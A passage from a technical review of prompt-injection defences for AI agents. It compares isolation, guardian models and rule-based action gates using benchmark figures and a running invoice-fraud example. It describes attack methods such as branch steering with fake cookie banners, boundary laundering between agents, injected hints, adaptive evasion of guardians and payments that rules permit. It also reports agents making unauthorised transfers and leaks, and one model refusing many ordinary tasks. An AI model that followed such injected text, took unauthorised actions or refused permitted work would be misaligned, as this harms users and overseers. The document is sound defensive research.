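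They tested utility on OSWorld, a set of tasks in real desktop programs, and report that the design retains up to 57 percent of a frontier model's performance. Without isolation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 of the automatically graded tasks. With isolation, it completed 62 of these (57 percent) within five attempts, but only 31 on a single attempt. The 57 percent figure applies only if someone can pick out the successful attempt, and for a task such as a payment, a failed attempt may already have done harm.

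Foerster and colleagues also report a gain of up to 19 percent for small models. UI-TARS, an open model with 7 billion parameters, completed 60 of the 339 graded tasks without isolation. With isolation, it completed 51 on a single attempt and 77 within three attempts, so the gain comes from the extra attempts. The planner probably helped as well. Three very different screen-reading models all scored 65 to 68 percent on the same 60 tasks when isolated, which suggests the planner mattered much more than the reader.

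An attacker can't add an action to these plans, but can influence which branch runs. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. In their example, an advert contains a fake cookie banner. Most plans include a step that looks for a cookie banner and dismisses it, so the reader returns the fake banner's position. The agent then clicks through to the attacker's site, using only actions that were already in the plan.

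The two defences tested both resemble the verifiers in Zhang and colleagues' evidence gate. Checking the page's code exposed the fake banner in simple adverts, but not in interactive ones, where the attacker could rewrite the relevant part of the code. The other defence, a second model that checked the screenshot, couldn't catch fake banners without also rejecting many legitimate clicks. Another attack made tiny changes to an advert's pixels and got past even the strictest version.

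Planning in advance also used far fewer tokens here than planning step by step. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, or 6.57 times as many with the second model checking each click. A version based on FIDES completed a similar share of tasks but used 29.6 times as many tokens, because it resent the whole history to the planner at every step.

### Agents that call other agents

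Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, one of which takes the user's request and passes parts of it to specialists. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that such a system can be insecure even when every agent uses CaMeL.

Suppose one assistant handles the office manager's request, and a separate payments agent makes transfers. The assistant's program has a reader summarise the invoice, then sends the payments agent the message "Pay this bill:" followed by the summary. The assistant's planner never receives the hidden line, but the summary carries it to the payments agent. That agent treats the whole message as its user's request, so its planner takes the hidden line as a trusted instruction and writes a plan that follows it. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. They produced it with GPT-5.2 in a system that sends summaries of job applications over Slack,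 where an instruction hidden in a database made the notification agent also email the applicants' details to an outsider.

They also prove that if agents can pass on what their tools return, then in any system with at least two agents and one untrusted source, there is some request for which that source can shape another agent's plan.

Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into two parts. One is the instruction, which the interpreter prevents from depending on anything a tool has returned. The other part holds everything else in variables, which keep their labels and which the receiving planner can't read. For the test, AgentDojo's tools were divided among specialist agents, and 949 attacks were run on each of five models. Utility is the share of the 97 ordinary tasks completed when there is no attack.

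| | Attack success: no CaMeL | Attack success: CaMeL in each agent | Attack success: multi-CaMeL | Utility: no CaMeL | Utility: CaMeL in each agent | Utility: multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
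| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

All the attacks that succeeded when CaMeL ran in each agent used boundary laundering, and multi-CaMeL stopped every one. But these attacks were already rare. For GPT-4.1, multi-CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 0.5 percent to zero and lowered utility by another 13 points. Utility fell most for the models that were most vulnerable to attack.

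With GPT-5.5, no attack succeeded even without a defence, so multi-CaMeL lowered utility by 21 points with no measurable security gain. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this doesn't make GPT-5.5 immune, since adaptive attacks in a large public contest exposed weaknesses in every frontier model tested. The case for separation with such a model depends on attacks that aren't in the benchmark.

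Claude Fable 5's utility is hard to interpret because it refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, possibly because it recognised AgentDojo as a security test. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its utility fell only from 91.1 to 84.4 percent. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered utility by only 8 points for GPT-5.5 but by about 20 for Fable 5, so the loss varies with both the model and the kind of work.

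Most of the failures came from committing to a plan too early. Some produced wrong results even without an attacker. When a specialist couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for a similar machine or nearby dates, and the program used it as if it were the data requested. An invoice assistant with the same fault might pay last month's bill.

The policies were off, as in the computer-use experiments. Peters-Gill and colleagues explain that any choice of policies would have been arbitrary and would have affected the results. The zeros they report therefore concern the choice of actions, and untrusted data can still influence which branch the agents take. The interpreter also inherits CaMeL's failure to track branches that a program doesn't take, so in rare cases untrusted data could still reach an instruction.

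### Twin Agent: letting a short hint through

Some tasks can't follow a plan made in advance. Fixing a bug, for example, means reading the report, trying something, looking at the result and trying again. For such tasks, Hu and colleagues relax the rule that no free text may pass from the reader to the planner. Their Explore Agent reads everything but can't act, while their Safe Agent acts without reading untrusted text. At each step, the Explore Agent reviews what the Safe Agent has done and may send it one hint of at most 100 or 200 characters. Another model checks each hint for signs of an injection.

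The design relies on the observation that persuading a recent model to misbehave usually takes a long message. A useful hint can be short, because the Explore Agent only has to give the Safe Agent what it needs for its next step.

| Test and model | Defence | Utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | None | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Isolation with no messages | 0% | 0% |
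| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| Customer records and finance, GPT-5.2 | None | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 95.0% | 3.3% |

On these figures, Twin Agent loses almost no utility, although the AgentDojo average includes a drop from 90.5 to 66.7 percent on the Slack tasks. The comparison with strict isolation in the first test is unfair, since an agent that learns nothing about a bug can't fix it. Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent, which passes on file and line numbers, would have been a more useful comparison. The design costs about twice as much to run as an undefended agent.

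Hu and colleagues also designed an attack specifically against Twin Agent. They used another model to write and refine short hints that might persuade the Safe Agent to delete a file or add a secret code. Then they hid an instruction in the bug report for the Explore Agent to copy such a hint word for word, which it did every time. At least one malicious hint got past the checking model in 57 of 232 tasks, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11 of the 232 (4.7 percent).

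When Hu and colleagues repeated those 11 tasks five times each, the attack never succeeded, so they attribute the earlier successes to chance. But an attacker may be able to keep trying. If each bug report had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, an attacker who filed 20 of them would succeed at least once about 60 percent of the time. Because of the cost, Hu and colleagues didn't try attacks that adapt over several steps. They also offer no formal guarantee.

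The length limit helps against persuasion, which takes many words, but much less against a false value. For example, "Harlow Paper's account is now 41827736" is under 50 characters, looks like an ordinary fact and contains no instruction for the checking model to find. An invoice assistant built this way would still need a gate that compares the account number with the supplier list.

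## Benchmark experiments on guardian models

A gate that compares account numbers with a supplier list works only if somebody has written the list and the rule. A guardian model can do without them, because it judges each case from the information it receives. Guardians differ mainly in what they inspect. For the Harlow Paper invoice, a guardian could inspect:

- the incoming text, by searching the invoice for instructions before the assistant reads it
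- the proposed action, by comparing the transfer with what the office manager asked for
- the cause of the action, by testing whether the assistant would still propose this transfer if the invoice had less power to steer it
- the assistant's activations, which are the numbers its neural network computes as it works, by looking for a pattern that accompanies unauthorised actions

PromptArmor prompts an off-the-shelf language model to delete injected instructions from a document before the agent reads it. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested it on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. PromptArmor cut the average success rate of four static attacks from 16.9 to 0.5 percent, but they suspect that its model's training data included the wording of those attacks. When software repeatedly rewrote the attacks using knowledge of the defence, 18 of 61 succeeded.

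One message that got past PromptArmor describes a "post-onboarding protocol" that requires sending the messages from every Slack channel to an outside website. It reads like office policy and contains no phrase like "ignore previous instructions". PIGuard, a classifier trained to detect injections, did worse. Adaptive attacks got past it in 32 of the 61 cases, and the agent completed 35 percent of ordinary tasks with it and 58 percent without it.

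### AttriGuard: running the step again

AttriGuard, the defence that He and colleagues propose, inspects the cause of an action. It checks each tool call in four steps:

1. The agent proposes a call in the ordinary way.
2. Another model rewrites all the untrusted text the agent has read, keeping the facts but weakening anything that might steer the agent. It turns structured data into plain sentences, and "You should send the report" into "The text states that the report should be sent". A stricter setting also weakens any reasons the text gives for acting.
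3. The same agent receives the rewritten text, together with the true record of its earlier actions, and proposes its next call again.
4. If the second proposal contains the same call, the software runs it. If the tool is the same but the arguments differ, a judge model decides whether the call still fits the user's request. If the tool is missing, the software blocks the call and warns the agent.

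Keeping the true record of earlier actions stops the two runs from diverging for harmless reasons. A simpler design has the agent work only from the rewritten text, but rewriting loses details. In a test with GPT-4.1-mini, that design completed 62 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 71 percent for AttriGuard.

The main tests used four agents: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. AttriGuard reduced the success of static attacks to zero or nearly zero on all of them. The table gives detailed results for two of the agents, with times from runs under one of the attacks.

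| Agent | Defence | Utility without an attack | Attack success, average of four attacks | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 57.6% | 16.9% | 11.5 |
| | PromptArmor | 54.3% | 0.5% | 21.1 |
| | CaMeL | 38.0% | 0% | 165.5 |
| | AttriGuard | 67.4% | 0% | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 59.8% | 15.5% | 14.2 |
| | PromptArmor | 56.5% | 1.1% | 17.7 |
| | CaMeL | 37.0% | 0% | 105.4 |
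| | AttriGuard | 54.3% | 0% | 41.2 |

AttriGuard made tasks take about three times as long. On Llama it also doubled the agent's own token use, not counting tokens used by the models that rewrite and judge. Utility on Gemini rose by 10 points, probably by chance or because AttriGuard adds an instruction about grouping calls together, since a guard that only blocks calls shouldn't help with ordinary work.

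These results exclude some of the hardest cases. He and colleagues removed 62 of 944 attack cases, including those in which the user lets untrusted content fully decide an action or a critical argument. For example, an office manager might ask the assistant to pay whatever account the invoice lists. Rewriting the hidden line as "the text states that the payment should go to account 41827736" may not help, because the assistant still needs an account number and finds one in that sentence.

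In the adaptive tests, the attacker saw the defence's decisions and had 200 attempts per case. AttriGuard, on its stricter setting, failed in 4 of 61 cases with Gemini and 6 of 61 with Llama. Raising the limit to 500 attempts with Gemini produced no further failures. Every successful attack had the same goal of making the agent visit a particular website. The successful text was a mild hint that more information was available there. It contained no command for the defence to weaken, and visiting the site looked like a reasonable part of the task.

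### AgentVisor: auditing the proposed call

Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, put a second model between the agent and its tools. This auditor never receives the raw text of emails or web pages. It gets the developer's instructions, the user's request, the proposed call and a tidy history of earlier calls with short summaries of their results. It then makes three checks in order:

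- Suitability: would an assistant in this role use this tool at all?
- Taint: does the call serve a goal that the user's request supports?
- Integrity: do the arguments match the people, places and limits that the user named or that earlier steps established?

If a check fails, the auditor sends the agent a note with the rule it broke, the reason and what it may still do. The agent then gets one chance to propose a better call. In the published algorithm, the corrected call runs without a second audit. AgentVisor is therefore not quite an action gate as defined here, since the corrected call will run even if it is also unsafe.

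The correction step preserves much of the agent's utility. When the system blocked unsafe calls without offering a correction, the agent completed 13 percent of its tasks under indirect injection, compared with 67 percent when it could try again.

The table shows AgentDojo results for the strongest of seven static attacks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the auditor.

| Agent | Attack success, before → after | Utility under attack, before → after | Utility without an attack, before → after |
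|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.1% → 0.7% | 57.7% → 63.8% | 85% → 85% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.2% → 0.9% | 88.7% → 87.1% | 87.5% → 90% |

With AgentVisor, tasks took 1.4 times as long without an attack and 1.7 times as long with one, a smaller slowdown than with AttriGuard. The figures in the last column are less precise than they look, because the test probably used about 40 tasks. All of the study's figures for this measure are multiples of 2.5, and no whole number of AgentDojo's 97 tasks gives exactly 85 percent.

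Ying and colleagues also tried injections aimed at the defence itself, such as an order to ignore the security check, and none succeeded. This is a weak test because the auditor never receives the text containing the order. An attacker who understood the design would instead try to make the agent propose a call that looks correct. In the invoice case, the user named no account, so the integrity check could compare the account number only with the history. If the invoice summary in that history includes the attacker's number, the call passes.

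### Influence and authority

*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guardians that measure influence can tell legitimate influence on an agent's actions from unauthorized influence. For example, if a user tells an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number, the agent has to look it up. The result legitimately influences the transfer because the user chose Alice. A web page that changes the recipient to Mallory also influences the transfer, but it has no authority to do so.

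The experiment used 24 cases, each with two versions of the same authorised action. In one version the user supplied a value the action needed, and in the other a legitimate tool returned the same value. Two open models, one Llama and one Gemma, scored each version with a measure reconstructed from CausalArmor, a guard that compares how strongly the user's request and the untrusted text each support an action.

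Moving the value from the user to the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases, with both models. The average shift was 1.18 with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma. Matched unauthorised actions scored worse than authorised ones by only 0.53 with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma. With the threshold set to flag no authorised actions, the measure caught 12 of 48 unauthorised ones with Llama and 18 of 48 with Gemma.

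AgentWatcher finds the text that influenced a call, then uses a model to reason about that text with explicit rules. When it flags a call, the surrounding software cancels the call and deletes earlier tool results from the agent's context. Ahad and colleagues ran AgentWatcher on the same 24 cases.

| External text | Authorised actions flagged | Unauthorised actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | 4 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
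| Conflicts with the user | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

In a separate test on 200 inputs, turning on AgentWatcher cut attack success from 16 to 0 percent, but it also cut utility from 60 to 28 percent. It stopped about 32 attacks and caused about 64 more tasks to fail. Some caution is reasonable when a document contradicts the user, but a guardian that stops every action in such cases lets an attacker delay Harlow Paper's real payment by adding one contradictory sentence to the invoice.

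AttriGuard let through every run classed as harmless, but on matched pairs of calls it blocked 113 of 240 authorised ones (47.1 percent) and 87 of 240 unauthorised ones (36.3 percent). With only 24 underlying cases, that difference could be due to chance, so the experiment gives no evidence that AttriGuard blocks unauthorised calls more often. More unauthorised calls got through because of the replay step, which lets a call run without further review if it exactly matches the second proposal. This happened with 138 of the unauthorised calls and 70 of the authorised ones. Of the calls that reached the judge, it blocked 85 percent of the unauthorised ones and 66 percent of the authorised ones.

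AttriGuard appeared to do better in complete runs. On 14 natural tasks with a conflicting instruction in the external text, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without the defence and 2 of 70 with it. The agent went on to do the right thing in 12 of the 13 cases where AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised call, but it recovered in none of the 9 cases where AttriGuard blocked an authorised one.

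Ahad and colleagues also found a bug in the version they tested. If a block left the agent with only empty results, the software could skip the check on the next batch of calls. As a result, 18 of 168 privileged calls ran unchecked, and two of those, probably the two failures among the defended runs, carried out the unauthorised action. A small patch restored the check. Anderson's requirement that a monitor run on every access therefore applies to a guardian's software as much as to a policy gate.

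### How often judges are wrong

The simplest way to inspect an agent's action is to show a model the task and the proposed tool call and have it answer "allow" or "block". *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) tests this method on 1,081 tool calls. It proposes a Layered Governance Architecture with four layers: a sandbox, a judge, permission tokens for messages between agents, and an audit log. The tests mainly concern the judge.

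The main comparison used 457 malicious calls, which came from injections or poisoned documents, and 464 legitimate ones. Each range in the table covers the original Chinese test set and its English machine translation.

| Judge | Malicious calls blocked | Legitimate calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 94.3–95.8% | 27.5–29.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8–98.0% | 37.5–37.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 95.0–96.5% | 23.7–34.1% |
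| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.2–98.5% | 9.7–20.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.0–95.4% | 3.2–12.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then GPT-4o-mini | 91.9–92.6% | 1.9–6.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then Qwen2.5-14B | 94.7–95.6% | 6.0–9.7% |

In the last two rows, a second judge reviews every call that the first one blocks, and the system blocks the call only if both agree. This setup cuts false alarms but misses more attacks than the first judge alone. It also takes about three seconds per call, compared with one second for GPT-4o-mini.

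All the judges catch most of the attacks, but their false-alarm rates differ much more than their detection rates. GPT-4o-mini's false-alarm rate rose from 3.2 to 12.3 percent when it judged the same calls in English, so a rate measured on one set of calls may not hold for another. GPT-4o-mini's results may also be too favorable because it wrote the test cases.

The judges had more trouble with 120 malicious plugins, which do their advertised job but also something harmful, such as a document summariser that also sends data to an outside address. The judges with reasonable false-alarm rates caught 75 to 94 percent of these plugins. Calls to them are harder to reject because part of each call serves the task.

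### What a small false-alarm rate does to a busy agent

The judge with the best single-model results in the table blocked 93 percent of malicious tool calls and 3.2 percent of legitimate ones.

| | 1 call in 100 is malicious | 1 call in 1,000 is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious calls | 100 | 10 |
| Malicious calls blocked | 93 | 9 |
| Legitimate calls blocked | 317 | 320 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 23% | 3% |

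Although the judge is right about most calls, most of its blocks are mistakes because legitimate calls are much more common than unsafe ones. Ge calculates the same share of correct blocks, 23 percent, for the first column. With the English false-alarm rate of 12.3 percent, that share falls to 7 percent.

The burden also grows with the length of a task. If the errors are independent, the chance that a legitimate task of n calls suffers at least one false block is

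1 − (1 − f)ⁿ,

where f is the false-alarm rate. For f = 3.2 percent and 20 calls, this is 48 percent. The two-judge system with f = 1.9 percent brings it down to 32 percent. To interrupt only one 20-call task in 20, a judge would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.26 percent, far below any in the table. Real errors probably cluster, so some kinds of task would fail repeatedly and others hardly ever.

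Checking fewer calls helps more than slightly improving the judge. If only the transfer at the end of a 20-call task goes to the judge, the chance of a false block falls back to 3.2 percent. Ge suggests letting low-risk calls, such as reading a file, skip the judge. Deciding which calls are low-risk is difficult, though. In Dongol's summariser example, fetching a web page leaked the user's account number, even though a fetch looks like a read.

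### Reading the agent's activations

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, built a guardian that checks an agent's activations instead of reading text. This gate runs after the agent has reasoned about a step and before it writes the tool call. It computes a weighted sum of the activations and raises an alarm if the sum passes a threshold.

They found the weights using pairs of simulated tasks that differ in one fact, such as a policy line or a message from the owner. That fact makes the same action authorised in one task and unauthorised in the other, so recognising risky kinds of action is not enough to tell them apart. The agent commits most of the violations in these tests without an attacker, so the results are closer to an unsafe action rate than an attack success rate.

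On the first alarm, the software adjusts the agent's activations in a direction associated with staying within its permissions, and the agent writes the step again. On later alarms, the system stops and an approver decides. The tests used a simulated approver that applied the correct rule, which a real approver might not do.

| Agent | Unauthorised action taken, no gate → gate | Authorised work completed, no gate → gate |
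|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 70% → 9% | 99.5% → 100% |
| Qwen3.8 | 41% → 7% | 95.5% → 95% |
| Muse | 35% → 20% | 100% → 99.5% |
| gpt-oss | 78% → 60% | 93% → 93.5% |

The rates without a gate are high because each unauthorised run started just before a point where the agent had previously broken its permissions. In ordinary runs, agents that had read the decisive fact broke their permissions in 2 to 13 percent of cases. The gate helped every model, though it helped gpt-oss much less. It sent requests to the approver at most about once in every two authorised tasks, and usually far less often.

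The gate's main advantage over a text-reading monitor is that it uses less computation and time. The monitor in the comparison reads about 4,000 tokens for each action, including the agent's written reasoning, and uses 4 to 64 times as much computation as the agent's turn. The activation check needs roughly a billionth of the monitor's computation. The gate takes 32 to 97 milliseconds per call, compared with 33 seconds for the monitor.

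The activation check was no more accurate than the monitor. It scored 0.941 at separating violations from permitted actions, and the monitor scored 0.944, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. By that point the agent has usually written down its plan, so the monitor can read it. Fayyazi and colleagues suggest running the activation check, which takes little compute, on every action and sending only the actions it flags to a slower model or a person.

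The original gate did no better than chance at detecting prompt injection on AgentDojo. At a threshold that flagged 10 percent of benign actions, it flagged only 7 percent of injected calls with gpt-oss and 9 percent with Gemma-4. AgentDojo's standard attack signs the injection in the user's name, and the agents treated it as a real request in their reasoning. Their activations then resembled those of an agent doing authorised work.

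After the weights were refitted on 29 AgentDojo tasks, attack success on 68 other tasks fell from 11.7 to 5.7 percent with Gemma-4 and from 28.5 to 17.5 percent with gpt-oss, and utility changed by less than 2 points. These attack success rates are still much higher than those with AttriGuard or AgentVisor, although the agents and attacks differed. The method requires access to a model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can't add it. Fayyazi and colleagues didn't test it on agents trained to hide their intentions from it.

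### Where a guardian's judgement is worth having

The best argument for guardians is that nobody can write down every action a request allows, a point Ge makes about tasks given in ordinary language. If a user asks for a summary of an email and the agent tries to forward it, AgentVisor's taint check can flag the action without a rule about forwarding. A supplier list doesn't show whether the firm cancelled an order last week, but a guardian with the right correspondence could detect the cancellation. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which deals with agents that improve themselves, calls LLM judges the only scalable option for evaluating meaning.

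Part of a guardian model's evidence usually comes from the attacker. AttriGuard's rewriting model reads the untrusted text directly. AgentVisor's auditor and Ge's judges don't, but they read arguments written by an agent that has. When Ge wrote 30 calls to evade the judges, detection dropped from over 90 percent to 50 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 63 percent for two Qwen models. Calls that invoked some authority were the hardest to catch, with detection rates of 30 to 50 percent. The sample is small, but Ge wrote the calls without automated search or knowledge of the particular judge.

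Guardians can also make the same mistakes as the agent. AttriGuard's replay uses the agent's own model, so a call passes whenever the rewritten text still misleads that model. The activation gate missed injections because it depends on the agent's interpretation of what the user authorised. Using a strong separate model is not a reliable fix, since GPT-5.4 judges allowed most unsafe actions in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

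*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* proposes that a rejection by ordinary code should override a model's approval. If every action must pass both a policy gate and a guardian, a fooled guardian can't let through anything the rules forbid, but it can still miss a harmful action that they allow, such as the £1,900 transfer under a £2,000 limit. However, the false alarms from the two checks add up. If the rules wrongly block 5 percent of legitimate calls and the guardian wrongly blocks 3 percent, together they could block up to 8 percent.

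## Benchmark experiments on rule-based action gates

Persuasive text can't override a policy gate's rules, but the gate enforces mistaken rules as strictly as good ones. Experiments on these gates therefore test both whether rules can separate unsafe actions from legitimate ones and whether anyone can write the right rules.

### How a policy gate decides

Checking only the name of the tool isn't enough for the invoice assistant, which needs the transfer tool for honest payments. A more useful gate also checks the call's arguments, what has happened earlier in the task, who owns the things the call affects, and whether the user has consented. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a gate that can check all of these. A rule of this kind for the invoice assistant might read:

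```
allow send_money(from, to, amount, invoice) when
    from is the firm's own account
    and to is the account listed for this invoice's supplier
    and amount is at most £2,000
    and the assistant has opened this invoice
    and no earlier payment has this invoice number
    and the office manager has confirmed this account and amount
```

The gate denies any call that no rule allows. Here is how it would treat two payments:

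| Check | £1,200 to Harlow Paper's listed account | £1,200 to account 41827736, from the hidden line |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | Passes | Passes |
| Ownership: the firm's own account | Passes | Passes |
| Argument: recipient | Passes | Fails |
| Argument: amount | Passes | Passes |
| Earlier events: invoice opened, not yet paid | Passes | Passes |
| Consent | Passes | Fails, since nobody confirmed this account |
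| Decision | Allow | Deny |

The result depends on where the gate gets its facts. LeanGuard takes them from the application's own records and a log of earlier events, so the line "the office manager has already approved this" in the invoice has no effect. Each confirmation covers one exact action and works once, so the assistant needs a new confirmation to pay the same invoice again.

LeanGuard divides its rules into permits, requirements and prohibitions, and combines them as follows:

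allow ⇔ (some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no check ends in an error).

In the invoice rule, the first line would be the permit and the conditions would be requirements. A broad permit can't override a failed requirement. The last term covers missing data. If the gate can't find the amount, it denies the payment. Rules can also refer to the past, for example by requiring that a supplier's details haven't changed since the office manager last checked them.

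### Progent: a policy for each task

The right limits depend on the task, and no developer can write a separate policy for every request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a policy for each request. Its rules allow or forbid a tool under conditions on the tool's arguments. The gate applies prohibitions first and denies any call the rules don't cover. When it denies a call, it returns the reason so that the agent can try something else.

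In the latest version, the policy develops in four steps:

1. The policy model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes an initial policy before the agent has read anything untrusted.
2. After each tool call, it decides whether the policy might need updating. It doesn't see the tool's result at this point.
3. If an update might help, it reads the result and proposes a new policy.
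4. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions, compares the two policies. A new policy that only removes permissions takes effect at once. One that would add any needs approval.

A new policy takes effect automatically only if the current policy already allows every call that the new one allows. For example, if a user asks a banking agent to send money to Apple without giving an account number, the initial policy has to allow transfers in general. Once the agent has looked up Apple's account, the policy can narrow to allow transfers only to that account.

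The solver guarantees that permissions don't grow without approval, but not that they narrow correctly. Suppose the invoice assistant's initial policy allows transfers to any account. If the policy model then takes the account number from the hidden line, it could restrict transfers to the attacker's account, and the solver would accept the change. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that injected text may lead an update to loosen the rules. The solver detects this, but the protection then depends on the approver.

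Later papers quote different AgentDojo results for Progent because the figures changed between versions of the paper. Attack success fell from 41.2 to 2.2 percent in the first version, from April 2025, and from 39.9 to 1.0 percent in the third, from 2026. Both used GPT-4o as the agent and as the policy model. In the third version's main test, the approver accepted every request for more permissions, to simulate a careless user. With manual approval, attack success was zero, and about 6 percent of updates needed a decision.

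Most of the protection came from the initial policy, which reduced attack success to 2.5 percent without any updates. Updates mattered more for utility. In the first version's tests, they raised the share of Slack tasks completed from 61.9 to 90.5 percent, because the agent often couldn't know which tools it needed until it had read some messages. Updates also require a capable model. When four weaker models wrote the policies, updates made attacks substantially more successful.

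Shi and colleagues also tried injections aimed at the policy model, such as a reminder to permit the tools the attack needed. These raised attack success to at most 4.0 percent overall, but to 12.5 percent in banking. Writing and updating policies increased the time per task from 4.5 to 13.25 seconds. The rule check took only 0.002 seconds of that.

### NOMOS: rules from a written policy

Many organisations already have written procedures, such as "pay only known suppliers". *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a compiler that turns such procedures into gate rules before the agent starts work. A language model reads each clause five times, each time expressing it with conditions from a fixed list, such as "recipient unknown". Ordinary code checks whether each rule can work with the agent's tools, and the compiler keeps the rules that most of the five readings support.

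The compiler needed its checks when it was tested on τ²-bench, where agents serve simulated customers under a company's written policy. The checking code repaired or rejected 37 percent of the 79 candidate rules for an airline and 13 percent of the 53 for a shop. The model turned the shop's requirement to authenticate the customer first into a rule that blocked every tool until that was done, including the two tools that authenticate customers. In a separate experiment without the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work at all.

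With the checked rules, the share of state-changing calls that broke policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent for the shop. These figures count only violations of a separate set of hand-written rules, so they omit breaches of any policy clause those rules don't cover. The airline agent made only a third as many changes as before, but the share of tasks it completed in all three attempts rose from 23 to 37 percent. Many of the blocked changes would have made the task fail anyway.

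AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a page for each of its four settings. The banking page became three rules:

- Money may go only to recipients whom the user has named or who appear in the account's transaction history.
- A new password must come from the user.
- The agent may not make a change that the user didn't ask for.

With these rules, the attack success rate in banking fell from 46.5 percent to zero for an agent running Gemma-4, and from 44.1 percent to zero for one running Llama 3.3 70B. In 122 of 288 cases, the Gemma agent attempted a call containing the attacker's account number or password, and the gate blocked every one. Another 144 attacks included false claims that the user had approved the payment or that the recipient was already known, and none succeeded.

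Checking the arguments of tool calls helped. AgentDojo's own tool filter, which removes whole tools before the agent starts, still let 11.8 percent of the banking attacks succeed with the same model. The agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks with the filter, 58.3 percent compared with 70.8 percent under NOMOS.

The cost of the rules varied enormously between settings. These are the results for Gemma-4:

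| Setting | Attack success, no gate → gate | Utility without an attack, no gate → gate |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% → 0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

In each setting, the main rule requires the user to have named the target of an action, with an exception in banking for known payees. Slack tasks often require the agent to message a person or open a link that it found in someone else's message. The attacks try to make the agent do the same thing, so the rule can't distinguish them from legitimate tasks. The same problem arises in one banking task, where the user asks the agent to pay a bill and the account number appears only on the bill. The gate refuses payments to both the attacker's account and the real one.

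### Payments that the rules allow

The zero for banking means that no attack reached its goal. In 8 of the 288 Gemma cases and 11 of the 140 Llama cases, an injection still led the agent to make a payment the user did not want, to somebody already in the transaction history.

In most of the Gemma cases, the attacker wanted a transfer whose text would reveal the account number of the user's recent dinner companion. The agent sent money to the companion instead. The Llama agent sent $41,250 across its 11 cases, including $40,000 in four instalments during a task in which the user had only asked a question. AgentDojo counts all of these attacks as failures because the attacker received nothing, but these cases would still count towards an unsafe action rate.

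The gate followed its rules in all these cases. The recipients were known, and the rule about unrequested changes treats any payment to a known recipient as requested. A permitted-action attack deliberately exploits this kind of gap. The attacker can be someone the rules already accept, such as a dishonest supplier, or can find a way to be accepted. For instance, an attacker might send the firm a small unsolicited payment. This would put the attacker's account in the transaction history, and the gate would then allow payments to it. AgentDojo's attacks can't create transactions, so the banking result doesn't test this method.

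An agent can send out private data the same way. In one travel task, the Llama agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named in the request. The written policy didn't forbid this, because it only bars sending such details to addresses the user hasn't named.

Shi and colleagues place attacks that use only permitted actions outside Progent's scope. Their example is an attacker who gets a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options. The agent needs permission to buy any of them, so a gate that grants only the permissions the task needs can't block the purchase.

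A stricter rule can close some of these gaps. Yu and colleagues suggest tying each payment to a request for that particular payment, but they haven't tested the idea. The consent condition in the invoice rule ties them this way by requiring confirmation of the account and the amount. It would stop the diverted payments, but a person would have to confirm every payment.

### LeanGuard: enforcement and its cost

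Sankar and colleagues wrote LeanGuard's rules in Lean, the proof-checking language, and proved that the gate's decisions match the formal meaning of those rules. The proof doesn't show that the rules match the company's policy. The team tested the gate on five Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

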